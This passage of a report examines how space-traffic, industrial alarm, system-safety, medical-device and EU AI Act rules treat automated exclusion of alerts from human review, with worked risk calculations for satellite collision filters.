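ISO describes human review in a note on the typical sequence of events. The sequence begins when a warning system notifies the operator of an "impending collision threat", so it too covers only events that have passed a threshold. Flight dynamics staff then study the conjunction, plan a manoeuvre, and either recommend it to management or make the decision with management.

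ISO requires warning providers to check the consistency and accuracy of outside data before using them, and says they should tell operators when a predicted path or covariance fails the check. This could catch some misleadingly low Pc values, but it would not have helped in the Iridium case, because the Pc of 2.6e-51 came from covariances that the military had produced itself, and the clause covers only data from others.

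NASA's handbook also recommends checking the data behind individual conjunctions, mainly to prevent manoeuvres that the data do not support. The same check could identify a low Pc caused by poor tracking, but the handbook does not recommend looking for such cases among events below the threshold. This is consistent with CARA's policy of treating a diluted Pc like any other.

### Software that moves satellites

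Both NASA and ISO accept that software may decide when a satellite moves. When a NASA mission uses such software, its agreement with CARA typically requires a simulation that predicts what the on-board system will do, a way to halt a planned manoeuvre for safety reasons, and a process for notifying CARA of every manoeuvre the satellite starts by itself.

In the handbook, NASA calls the ability to pause or abort a manoeuvre "imperative" and adds recommendations that mostly help other operators. An automated system should be able to suspend its own collision avoidance while another satellite moves. If a planned manoeuvre fails, the operator should quickly submit a new path for screening. Operators should also be able to tell each other that a satellite has the relevant data on board and will act on them.

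ISO requires every spacecraft to have one of six manoeuvrability categories. One covers satellites whose avoidance manoeuvres are computed automatically on the ground, and another covers those that decide on board. For the second group, ISO notes that people can only infer the satellite's decision from simulation or their understanding of the system. Knowing the category is useful to an operator whose spacecraft is approaching such a satellite, because nobody at the other company may know yet what it will do.

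These safeguards work when software plans a manoeuvre it should not make, but they do little when it wrongly closes a dangerous event, because there is no manoeuvre to halt or notify anyone about. A simulation of the on-board system could reveal such a mistake, but only if someone ran it on events the satellite had not acted on.

### What operators have to record

NASA's project managers produce two main documents for collision avoidance, a plan covering the spacecraft's design and an agreement with CARA covering its operation. They also decide how long to keep these documents and record any requirement they have adapted. An auditor could use the documents to see which rule a mission applied, but the binding document's five chapters do not require a list of the events closed under that rule.

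The closest provision to a check on closed events is the head of CARA's general task to "monitor the technical consistency and validity" of NASA's methods for predicting and evaluating close approaches. This task could easily include auditing low-risk events, but NASA does not specify a sample size, an interval between checks or an acceptable miss rate.

ISO requires operators and warning providers to keep written descriptions of how they detect, evaluate and respond to conjunctions. When two working satellites are involved, each organisation must also be able to explain its method and results to anyone unfamiliar with them. Operators and providers may have to agree in advance on severity thresholds, such as the values that trigger a warning or an alert. These requirements make the method easier to examine, but an operator can meet them without knowing how often the method fails.

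ISO's introduction notes that a satellite must survive many close approaches, so its cumulative chance of survival is "also important information". An operator could estimate this by summing Pc over all events, including closed ones, but the standard's threshold and documentation requirements do not include that sum.

ISO's list of definitions would also cause trouble for anyone keeping such records. It defines a false alarm as a test's failure to reject a false null hypothesis, and has no entry for a missed danger. The definition works if the null hypothesis, or default assumption, is that the objects will collide. NASA's analysts instead assume that the objects will miss each other, so the same definition would describe a missed collision. Two operators could therefore count opposite errors as false alarms.

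### The EU Space Act in late 2026

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025. In March 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a compromise text. *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026) would replace a largely declaratory article on orbital traffic with an operational system of priority for collision avoidance. Such rules help two operators settle which satellite gives way once both have noticed a conjunction, but they do not determine which conjunctions somebody has to notice.

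The proposed EU Space Act was still far from becoming law at the end of the year. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026), every member state kept a scrutiny reservation, a formal statement that it had not finished examining the proposal, throughout Cyprus's presidency in the first half of 2026. Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act* reported that EU space commissioner Andrius Kubilius hoped for agreement in the second half.

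The European Parliament's industry committee backed the plans in November, according to *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (The Brussels Times, 2026). But EU governments rejected another draft in December, according to *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (SatNews, 2026). The proposal therefore puts no duty on operators yet.

German and Polish representatives want the law to be compatible with international standards. If legislators build on ISO 23705, they will have to decide who the "decision authority" is, and could at the same time require checks below the threshold as well.

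### What TraCSS sends to operators

The US Department of Commerce is taking over civilian collision warnings from the military through its Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). As of October 2026, the system had 87 organisations with more than 11,380 satellites as pilot users, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space*. It runs a routine screening about every four hours, and operators can also submit a proposed manoeuvre and usually get results within minutes.

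TraCSS sends a CDM for every conjunction of an operator's satellites, whatever its Pc. The operator decides which messages to read, what threshold to use and whether to move the satellite. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) says only that an operator who receives a warning "may consider performing" a manoeuvre.

Exclusion still happens at the screening stage, and how much depends partly on the operator. TraCSS draws a box around each satellite and creates a message only if another object enters it. The box is larger for most low orbits if the operator has supplied the satellite's predicted path:

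| Lowest altitude of the orbit | Box using catalogue data | Box using the operator's path |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 km | 0.4 × 44 × 51 km | 2 × 25 × 25 km |
| 500–750 km | 0.4 × 25 × 25 km | 2 × 25 × 25 km |
| 750–1,200 km | 0.4 × 12 × 12 km | 2 × 25 × 25 km |
| 1,200–2,000 km | 0.4 × 2 × 2 km | 2 × 25 × 25 km |

In the highest of these bands, the second box has nearly 800 times the volume of the first. Screening with the operator's path also covers the next seven days, the period NASA recommends for low orbits, while screening with catalogue data covers five.

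The Pc in the messages can also depend on information from the operator. If nobody has supplied an object's size, TraCSS assumes a hard-body radius of 5 metres for a satellite, 3 metres for a rocket body and 1 metre for debris. The Office of Space Commerce warns that these defaults may overstate the risk for small objects. They can also understate it for large ones. If a satellite with a true radius of 10 metres approaches debris with a radius of 1 metre, their combined radius is 11 metres, but the defaults give 6. Pc grows roughly with the square of the combined radius, so an event with a Pc of 1e-4 would appear as about 3e-5, below the usual threshold for action.

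Operators who sign in to the TraCSS website first see a summary that includes a selection of high-risk conjunctions. Another page highlights each satellite's most serious events by time, Pc and miss distance. This is a sensible way to arrange a long list, but an operator who looks only at these highlights is using them as a filter. The handbook's description of the highlights gives no Pc at which an event becomes high-risk.

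Anyone who wants to audit closed events has to save the CDMs, because TraCSS deletes them from its main data service after 10 days and from its archive after 30. At a yearly audit, about eleven months of messages would be gone. The Office of Space Commerce has published a test dataset with an answer key, which warning providers can use to check their screening software. The dataset helps find calculation errors, but it cannot show whether an operator's own threshold closes dangerous events.

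The operator also keeps legal responsibility. The Office of Space Commerce provides TraCSS "as is", with no warranty that its data are error-free, and the US government is immune from lawsuits over the service.

### How the UK turns an event into an alert

The UK Space Agency's Monitor Space Hazards service sends automatic reports to satellite operators and separate alerts to government. Staff used to write the government alerts by hand and email them, a process that the agency's *Design of Conjunction Alert Service* describes as slow and prone to human error.

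The UK Space Agency designed a service that applies fixed criteria and sends standard alerts to one distribution list and priority alerts to another.

The UK Space Agency's *Alert Criteria for Government* sets out these conditions for conjunctions:

| Alert | UK-licensed object | Other object |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (standard) | Less than 5 days to TCA, Pc above 0.1%, and press interest | Less than 5 days to TCA, rated at least "Low Risk", and no manoeuvre expected |
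| Level 2 (priority) | Pc above 1%, and no manoeuvre expected | Pc above 5%, no manoeuvre expected, and significant press interest |

The National Space Operations Centre can also nominate an event for Level 1, apparently as a separate route. The agency labels the page a test design document, last reviewed in February 2026, so the live service may use different values.

These thresholds determine when officials are told about an event, so they are far higher than those for moving a satellite. A UK satellite with a Pc of 0.5% and no press interest would meet neither set of conditions, even though that Pc is 50 times the usual threshold for a manoeuvre. The operator would still receive its own report and could act on it.

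The agency considered letting government users choose their own criteria but decided against it. Users worried that they would not know what thresholds to set, and officials who received different notifications might respond in conflicting ways. Small satellite operators may also not know what thresholds to set in TraCSS, which leaves the choice to them.

Authorised staff can also send alerts manually, as often as they need to, either to a distribution list or to addresses they type in. The agency intends this for exceptional cases, such as a high risk to UK satellites or strong political or press interest. Staff can use it to send alerts that overly strict criteria would exclude, but only for events they already know about. A conjunction with a misleadingly low Pc is unlikely to attract press interest, and the design includes no routine check to bring it to their attention.

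## Alarm, medical-device and system-safety standards on excluding alerts

Oil refineries and chemical plants have detailed rules for keeping a warning from reaching a person without losing track of the danger, a subject the space standards barely cover. The main international text is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), known as IEC 62682, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted from the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2. The IEC also tried to keep it consistent with EEMUA 191, a guide that an association of engineering equipment users issued in 1999 and revised in 2007 and 2013.

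The 2022 edition of IEC 62682 is current, according to BSI's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023). The US standards body ANSI labels ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) "Historical" in its online store, so a company citing that edition of ISA-18.2 should check for a successor. Both standards must be bought, so the definitions and figures below come from a free summary, Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). Siemens sells alarm software and took most of its figures from the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2.

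### Which signals should be alarms

ISA defines an alarm as an indication of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response." Engineers should not set up an alarm if the operator does not need to act. They review each proposed alarm to confirm that it indicates something abnormal, calls for an action that prevents a defined consequence, and does not duplicate another alarm. They then record in a master database the alarm's cause, consequence, correct response and the time available to respond, so that staff can find out years later why it exists.

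By this definition, most conjunction data messages are not alarms, because an event with a Pc of 1e-12 requires no action from an operator. Leaving such messages unread is consistent with the standard, provided that someone has established in advance that they need no response.

Engineers set an alarm's priority from the severity of the consequences and the time left to respond. They don't consider probability, because an alarm signals a condition that already exists. A conjunction is a forecast, and almost any resulting collision would be catastrophic. An operator who ranked conjunctions by severity and time alone would put an event with a collision probability (Pc) of 1e-8 and six hours left above one with a Pc of 1e-3 and two days left. Satellite operators therefore have to use Pc earlier, when they decide which events count as alarms.

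Once they have done that, the two fields look more alike. ISA-18.2 recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority. In NASA's dataset, 4.5% of the events with a Pc above 1e-7 (318 of 7,045) were also above 1e-4.

Plants can also cut the number of alarms without hiding any condition for long. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the measurement has moved well back from the limit, so a tank level hovering around the limit produces one alarm instead of dozens. A delay postpones raising or clearing the alarm, typically by 15 to 60 seconds. Siemens cites a study in which delays, combined with other changes to the settings, reduced operators' alarm load by 45 to 90%. A satellite operator could apply a deadband by escalating an event when Pc reaches 1e-4 and keeping it escalated until Pc falls below, say, 1e-5. This would stop an event near the threshold from changing groups with every message.

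### Milford Haven and the limits on alarm rates

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff kept part of the plant running, and a valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and overflowed into the pipework of the flare, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

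In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or about 125 each per ten minutes. The refinery had given high priority to 87% of its alarms, so the priorities did little to help the operators choose between them. Siemens quotes the official investigation as finding that the operators abandoned the alarm system as "more of a hindrance than a help".

ISA-18.2 sets these targets for one operator's position, measured over at least 30 days:

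| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms an hour | 6 is very likely to be acceptable, 12 is the most an operator can manage |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 a day |

The Milford Haven operators faced about 60 times the maximum manageable average alarm rate. Ordinary control rooms often exceed that maximum too, and Siemens reports that many average one alarm a minute, five times the maximum.

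The separate limits for averages and peaks matter because a plant can have a quiet month and still overwhelm its operators during a single upset. Satellite teams have the same problem, but they should not copy the numbers, because six alarms an hour leaves ten minutes for each and an escalated conjunction may need four hours.

Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also lists the misreported valve, poor maintenance, a modification made without assessing its effects, and displays that gave no overview of the process. An operator with few alarms but a false valve reading could still have made the wrong decision.

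Missing alarms have also contributed to disasters. Siemens gives two examples from 2005. The tank overflow and fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England might not have happened if a gauge or safety switch had warned the operator. At the Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people, key level alarms did not alert operators to unsafe conditions.

A plant could meet all the alarm-rate targets in the table by switching off the wrong alarms. The targets would not reveal that kind of failure, so the rules on suppression have to protect against it.

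### Three ways to silence an alarm

Suppression means that the operator gets no alarm although the condition behind it is present. ISA-18.2 recognises three methods:

| Method | Who starts it and why | What ends it | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed by design | Engineers write logic that hides an alarm in certain plant states | The plant state changes | Review and authorisation of the logic, testing, a record of later changes |
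| Shelving | An operator hides a nuisance alarm for a while | A preset time limit | A list of all shelved alarms, a recorded reason |
| Out of service | Staff disable an alarm, usually for maintenance | Staff test it and return it to service | A documented reason, interim alarms where needed, a full list that staff check before restarting equipment |

Designed suppression can hide a low-flow alarm when the pump has stopped, since the operator already knows why nothing is flowing. It can also hide all but the most important alarms when a distillation column fails and sets off hundreds at once. The second kind is much harder to design because engineers have to decide in advance which alarms will matter in an emergency.

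IEC 62682 has separate clauses for each method, with extra requirements for "highly managed" alarms, a class that can include those critical to safety. It also has clauses on detecting unauthorised suppression and on auditing the whole system. Siemens recommends regularly comparing the running system's settings with the master database, which would reveal changes such as a limit altered from 10.0 to 99.99.

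Most automated exclusion of conjunctions resembles suppression by design, because a rule written in advance hides every event that meets its conditions. The height limits in TCAS and the low-altitude warning settings on Guam work the same way. Under the plant rules, controllers on Guam would have had a display listing the suppressed alarms, and auditors would have had reason to question the settings during the four years before the crash. But ISA (2019) notes that the standard states requirements without explaining how to meet them, so a careless audit could still have approved the settings.

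A list of suppressed alarms is easy to read when it has ten entries, but a satellite operator with thousands of excluded events would need to list the exclusion rules instead, with the number of events each rule closed and their total Pc. Shelving is the better model for exclusions based on missing data because the alarm returns automatically when the time limit expires, whereas Satcat's 48-hour rule does the reverse.

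### How much an operator's response counts for

An alarm reduces risk only if somebody responds correctly and in time. According to GlobalSpec, IEC 62682 leaves the design of automatic safety systems to a related standard, IEC 61511. The second edition of IEC 61511 was published in 2016 and amended in 2017. Its text is also sold, so the limits given here are the ones engineering guides commonly attribute to it.

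Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen with no protection, then multiply by the chance that each independent layer of protection fails:

Accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold risk reduction to be claimed for a protection layer that relies on the plant's ordinary control system. If the alarm comes from that system, this limit applies to the sensor, software, display and human response together. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection. With the alarm and operator, the company can claim at best one overflow in 100 years. If its target is one in 10,000 years, other layers have to supply the remaining factor of 100. If software wrongly hides the alarm, the tenfold reduction is lost.

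To claim more than a factor of ten, the company must design and manage the alarm as part of a safety system under the full standard. EEMUA 191 advises against claiming more than a factor of 100 for a human response, however simple the task and however many alarms prompt it.

ESA's calculation of how much risk a threshold removes makes no such allowance, because it assumes that every event above the threshold leads to a manoeuvre that removes all of the event's risk. If ESA limited the credit for human review to a factor of ten, a threshold designed to remove 90% of the risk would count as removing 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Conjunction analysts may well do better than a plant operator with ten minutes, because they have hours and can consult colleagues, but nobody has measured their miss rate. A fixed cap is a reasonable way to handle that uncertainty.

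IEC 61511 also covers temporarily disabling a safety function. The plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough in the meantime. The equivalent for a satellite team would be to decide what replaces the filter or the analyst before either becomes unavailable.

### Software whose failure hides a dangerous event

IEC 61508 is the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds. Its second edition dates from 2010. It too must be purchased, so this account also follows common engineering guides. No rule requires satellite operators to use it, but it deals directly with failures that nobody notices.

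The standard separates safe failures from dangerous ones. A filter that escalates a harmless conjunction fails safely, although it wastes an analyst's time. A filter that closes a conjunction heading for a collision fails dangerously, and the failure is also undetected if nothing draws attention to it. Designers first decide how reliable the safety function has to be, which gives a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions needed less than once a year, the levels are:

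| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

In the earlier invented example, the escalated events had a total Pc of 2.0e-3 a year, so one satellite would face a real collision among them about once in 500 years. If the operator can tolerate a risk of 1e-5 a year from wrongly closing such events, the filter can miss at most 0.5% of them, which is in the SIL 2 range.

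The machine-learning filters described earlier fall far short of that. The Turkish model's miss rate of 15% is too high even for SIL 1. Showing a miss rate of 1% requires 299 dangerous events, and that rate would only just reach SIL 2.

The standard also requires more than testing. Software faults come from mistakes in the specification, design or code, not from wear. Developers therefore have to use stricter methods at higher levels, trace every safety requirement through to a test, control later changes and obtain an independent assessment. These methods suit a fixed Pc threshold well but are harder to apply to a neural network, whose behaviour comes from its training data and not from a specification that a reviewer can check line by line.

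Regular testing can uncover faults that develop after the software is in use, such as a broken data feed. If such faults occur at a rate λ and staff test for them at intervals of T, the software is out of action without anyone knowing for this share of the time:

Hidden downtime ≈ λT/2

The factor of one half appears because a fault begins, on average, halfway between two tests. Suppose a feed fails silently once every two years, so λ is 0.5 a year. With monthly tests, the filter runs without the feed about 2% of the time, which by itself rules out SIL 2. Weekly tests reduce this to about 0.5%, and daily tests to less than 0.1%. An operator could test by inserting an artificial high-risk message and checking that the software escalates it. This takes little effort and protects against the weakness in Satcat's 48-hour rule, but it would not reveal a real event that the software misclassifies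 for some other reason.

### Severity, probability and who accepts the risk

The rules below come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of MIL-STD-882E, the US military's freely available system-safety standard. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the listing for the current version, Change 1. The rules apply only where a contract calls for the standard, so they cover military satellites but not most commercial ones.

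A programme assigns each hazard a severity and a probability. The worst severity, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A collision would usually qualify because of the financial loss. For a cheap satellite, the programme would have to decide whether long-lived debris counts as irreversible environmental damage.

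The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) adapts the standard to the US Air Force's space systems. It adds the loss of a satellite or its mission to the definition of an accident, and covers satellites in orbit as well as launches. It also includes near misses for reporting purposes. An operator that applied this to conjunctions would have to define a near miss, and could then count how many came from closed alerts.

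For a catastrophic hazard, the matrix gives three levels of risk. The probability figures are the standard's own examples, and the last column follows the department's acquisition rules:

| Probability over the system's life | Example figures | Risk level | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | 1e-3 or more | High | The military service's acquisition executive |
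| Remote | 1e-6 to 1e-3 | Serious | The program executive officer or an equivalent |
| Improbable | Below 1e-6 | Medium | The program manager |

The official has to accept the risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on these rules, separates the acceptance of serious and high risks from that of low and medium ones. If experience later shows that a risk is higher than first assessed, somebody with the right authority has to accept it again.

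A catastrophic hazard can never be rated a "low" risk, however improbable it is. Only eliminating the hazard removes it from the risk matrix, and warnings or training do not count as elimination.

### May software alone close an alert with a Pc of 1e-8?

Taken by itself, an alert with a catastrophic consequence and a Pc of 1e-8 counts as improbable, so its risk level is medium. The program manager can accept that risk, and the standard does not require a person to read the alert.

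But MIL-STD-882E assesses hazards over the life of a system, not individual alerts. The relevant hazard is a collision in any of the events that the software closes. A hundred alerts with a Pc of 1e-8 add up to 1e-6, which is no longer improbable. The satellite in the earlier invented example would receive that many in about nine days. Over a ten-year mission, the results are:

| What the assessment covers | Total Pc | Risk level |
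|---|---|---|
| One alert | 1e-8 | Medium |
| All events in the no-review group | 4.3e-4 | Serious |
| The same group after the operator adds 95 watchlist events a year | 1.4e-3 | High |

The change in the last row saved analysts 16 hours a year. Under this matrix, it would also move the decision from the program executive officer to the service's acquisition executive. That escalation may be excessive for two days' work a year, and the standard lets a programme adopt different definitions with formal approval. But the example shows why the person who sets a threshold should see the total risk of the alerts it excludes, not just the Pc of a typical alert.

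This calculation assumes that Pc is accurate and that the software works. The standard does not allow the second assumption, on the grounds that historical data can be used to estimate the failure probability of hardware but not of a software function. Programmes instead classify software by how much control it has and how severe the consequences could be.

A filter that decides whether an operator is told about a dangerous conjunction fits the second of five control categories, which includes software whose failure would "fail to prevent" an accident. If the severity is catastrophic, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If several independent mechanisms could catch the filter's mistakes, the filter falls into the third category and the programme can omit the code analysis.

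If the programme skips the required work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept a high risk. A risk that appears medium could therefore be rated high because the filter was not tested, even if Pc has not changed.

Software may thus close the alert without human review only if someone with the right authority has already accepted the total risk of the rule it applies. Approving the rule is a better use of a senior official's time than reading alerts with a Pc of 1e-8. This approval would not have protected Iridium 33, because the official would have accepted a risk calculated from incorrect covariances.

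The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk. Designing out the hazard comes first. Features that actively interrupt an accident rank above warnings, and warnings rank above procedures and training. By this ranking, Starlink's automatic manoeuvres are preferable to alerts that depend on an analyst, provided the software has passed the necessary analysis and tests.

### The US rule for software that sorts medical scans

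American regulators have addressed exclusion more directly for radiology. The federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2080 defines a class of software that sorts scans and notifies clinicians about urgent ones. FindLaw's copy of the definition includes the sentence "The device does not remove cases from a reading queue." The standard of care remains the default for every case. The section was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 21*.

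One product in this class, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. According to the description on Innolitics, which publishes records of cleared devices, the software does not remove cases from the queue or reorder them, and radiologists decide whether to look at the flagged images first.

This limits the harm from a miss. If radiologists read 12 flagged scans first and spend five minutes on each, an urgent scan that the software missed waits up to an hour longer. That delay could be serious for a patient with a collapsed lung, but a radiologist will still read the scan. The lack of a flag might make the radiologist less suspicious, as a "normal" label did in the earlier chest X-ray experiment.

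The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, describes effective triage in this class in terms of an area under the curve above 95%. This measure is acceptable for software that only prioritizes scans, but it would be weak evidence for removing them, as the first mammography simulation showed.

The rule defines one class of device, so it does not ban automated exclusion throughout American medicine. A manufacturer that wanted to sell software to clear scans with no reader would need a different route to approval, with evidence for that use. Spain's AITIC trial might help support such an application, though it has no results on interval cancers.

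### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting of use.

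Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to review every output. It generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain uses of remote biometric identification. A filter that closed alerts automatically could therefore comply. However, people cannot reverse a closure they cannot find, so effective oversight seems to require at least a searchable record of closed alerts and a way to reopen them. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to log events, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. By comparison, TraCSS deletes its conjunction messages after 30 days.

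The Act as adopted was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Developers therefore need to check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

Most satellite operators' collision filters probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Annex III covers safety components of "critical digital infrastructure", road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not list space operations. A fixed rule such as "close every event below 1e-7" is unlikely to count as AI under the Act, and systems used only for military purposes are exempt.

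Satellite internet may be an exception. The Act defines critical digital infrastructure by reference to another EU law, which includes public communications networks in that category and treats space as a separate sector. A machine-learning filter that protected a communications fleet from collisions could arguably be a safety component of such a network. This argument is plausible but untested, and it would not extend to scientific or Earth observation satellites.

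The Act applies more clearly to medical software. As adopted, it treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment, which would include most software that clears mammograms without a human reader. It leaves such requirements for civil aviation equipment to aviation law, so Article 14 does not apply directly to systems like TCAS.

### What each text permits, forbids or leaves open

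| Text | Permits | Forbids or requires | Leaves open | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62682 (2022), ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 | Silencing alarms by design, by shelving or by taking them out of service | Records, lists of suppressed alarms, control of changes and audits | How many real dangers suppression may hide | Summaries and IEC's free preview; full texts sold |
| IEC 61511 (2016) | Counting an operator's response as protection | No more than a tenfold reduction for an ordinary alarm | How reliable a particular operator is | Engineering guides; text sold |
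| IEC 61508 (2010) | Software in safety functions | Development and testing methods that match the required reliability | How to apply those methods to a trained model | Engineering guides; text sold |
| MIL-STD-882E (2012, Change 1 in 2023) | Automatic closure under a rule whose risk an official has accepted | Acceptance before exposure, and software analysis or a recorded high risk | Whether to assess alerts singly or together | Free 2012 text; acquisition rules for who accepts |
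| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Flagging urgent scans | Software in this class may not remove a scan from the queue | Approval of scan-clearing software by another route | Free legal text |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Automatic decisions that people can oversee | The ability to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Whether it covers collision filters on communications fleets | Free legal text; application dates subject to amendment |
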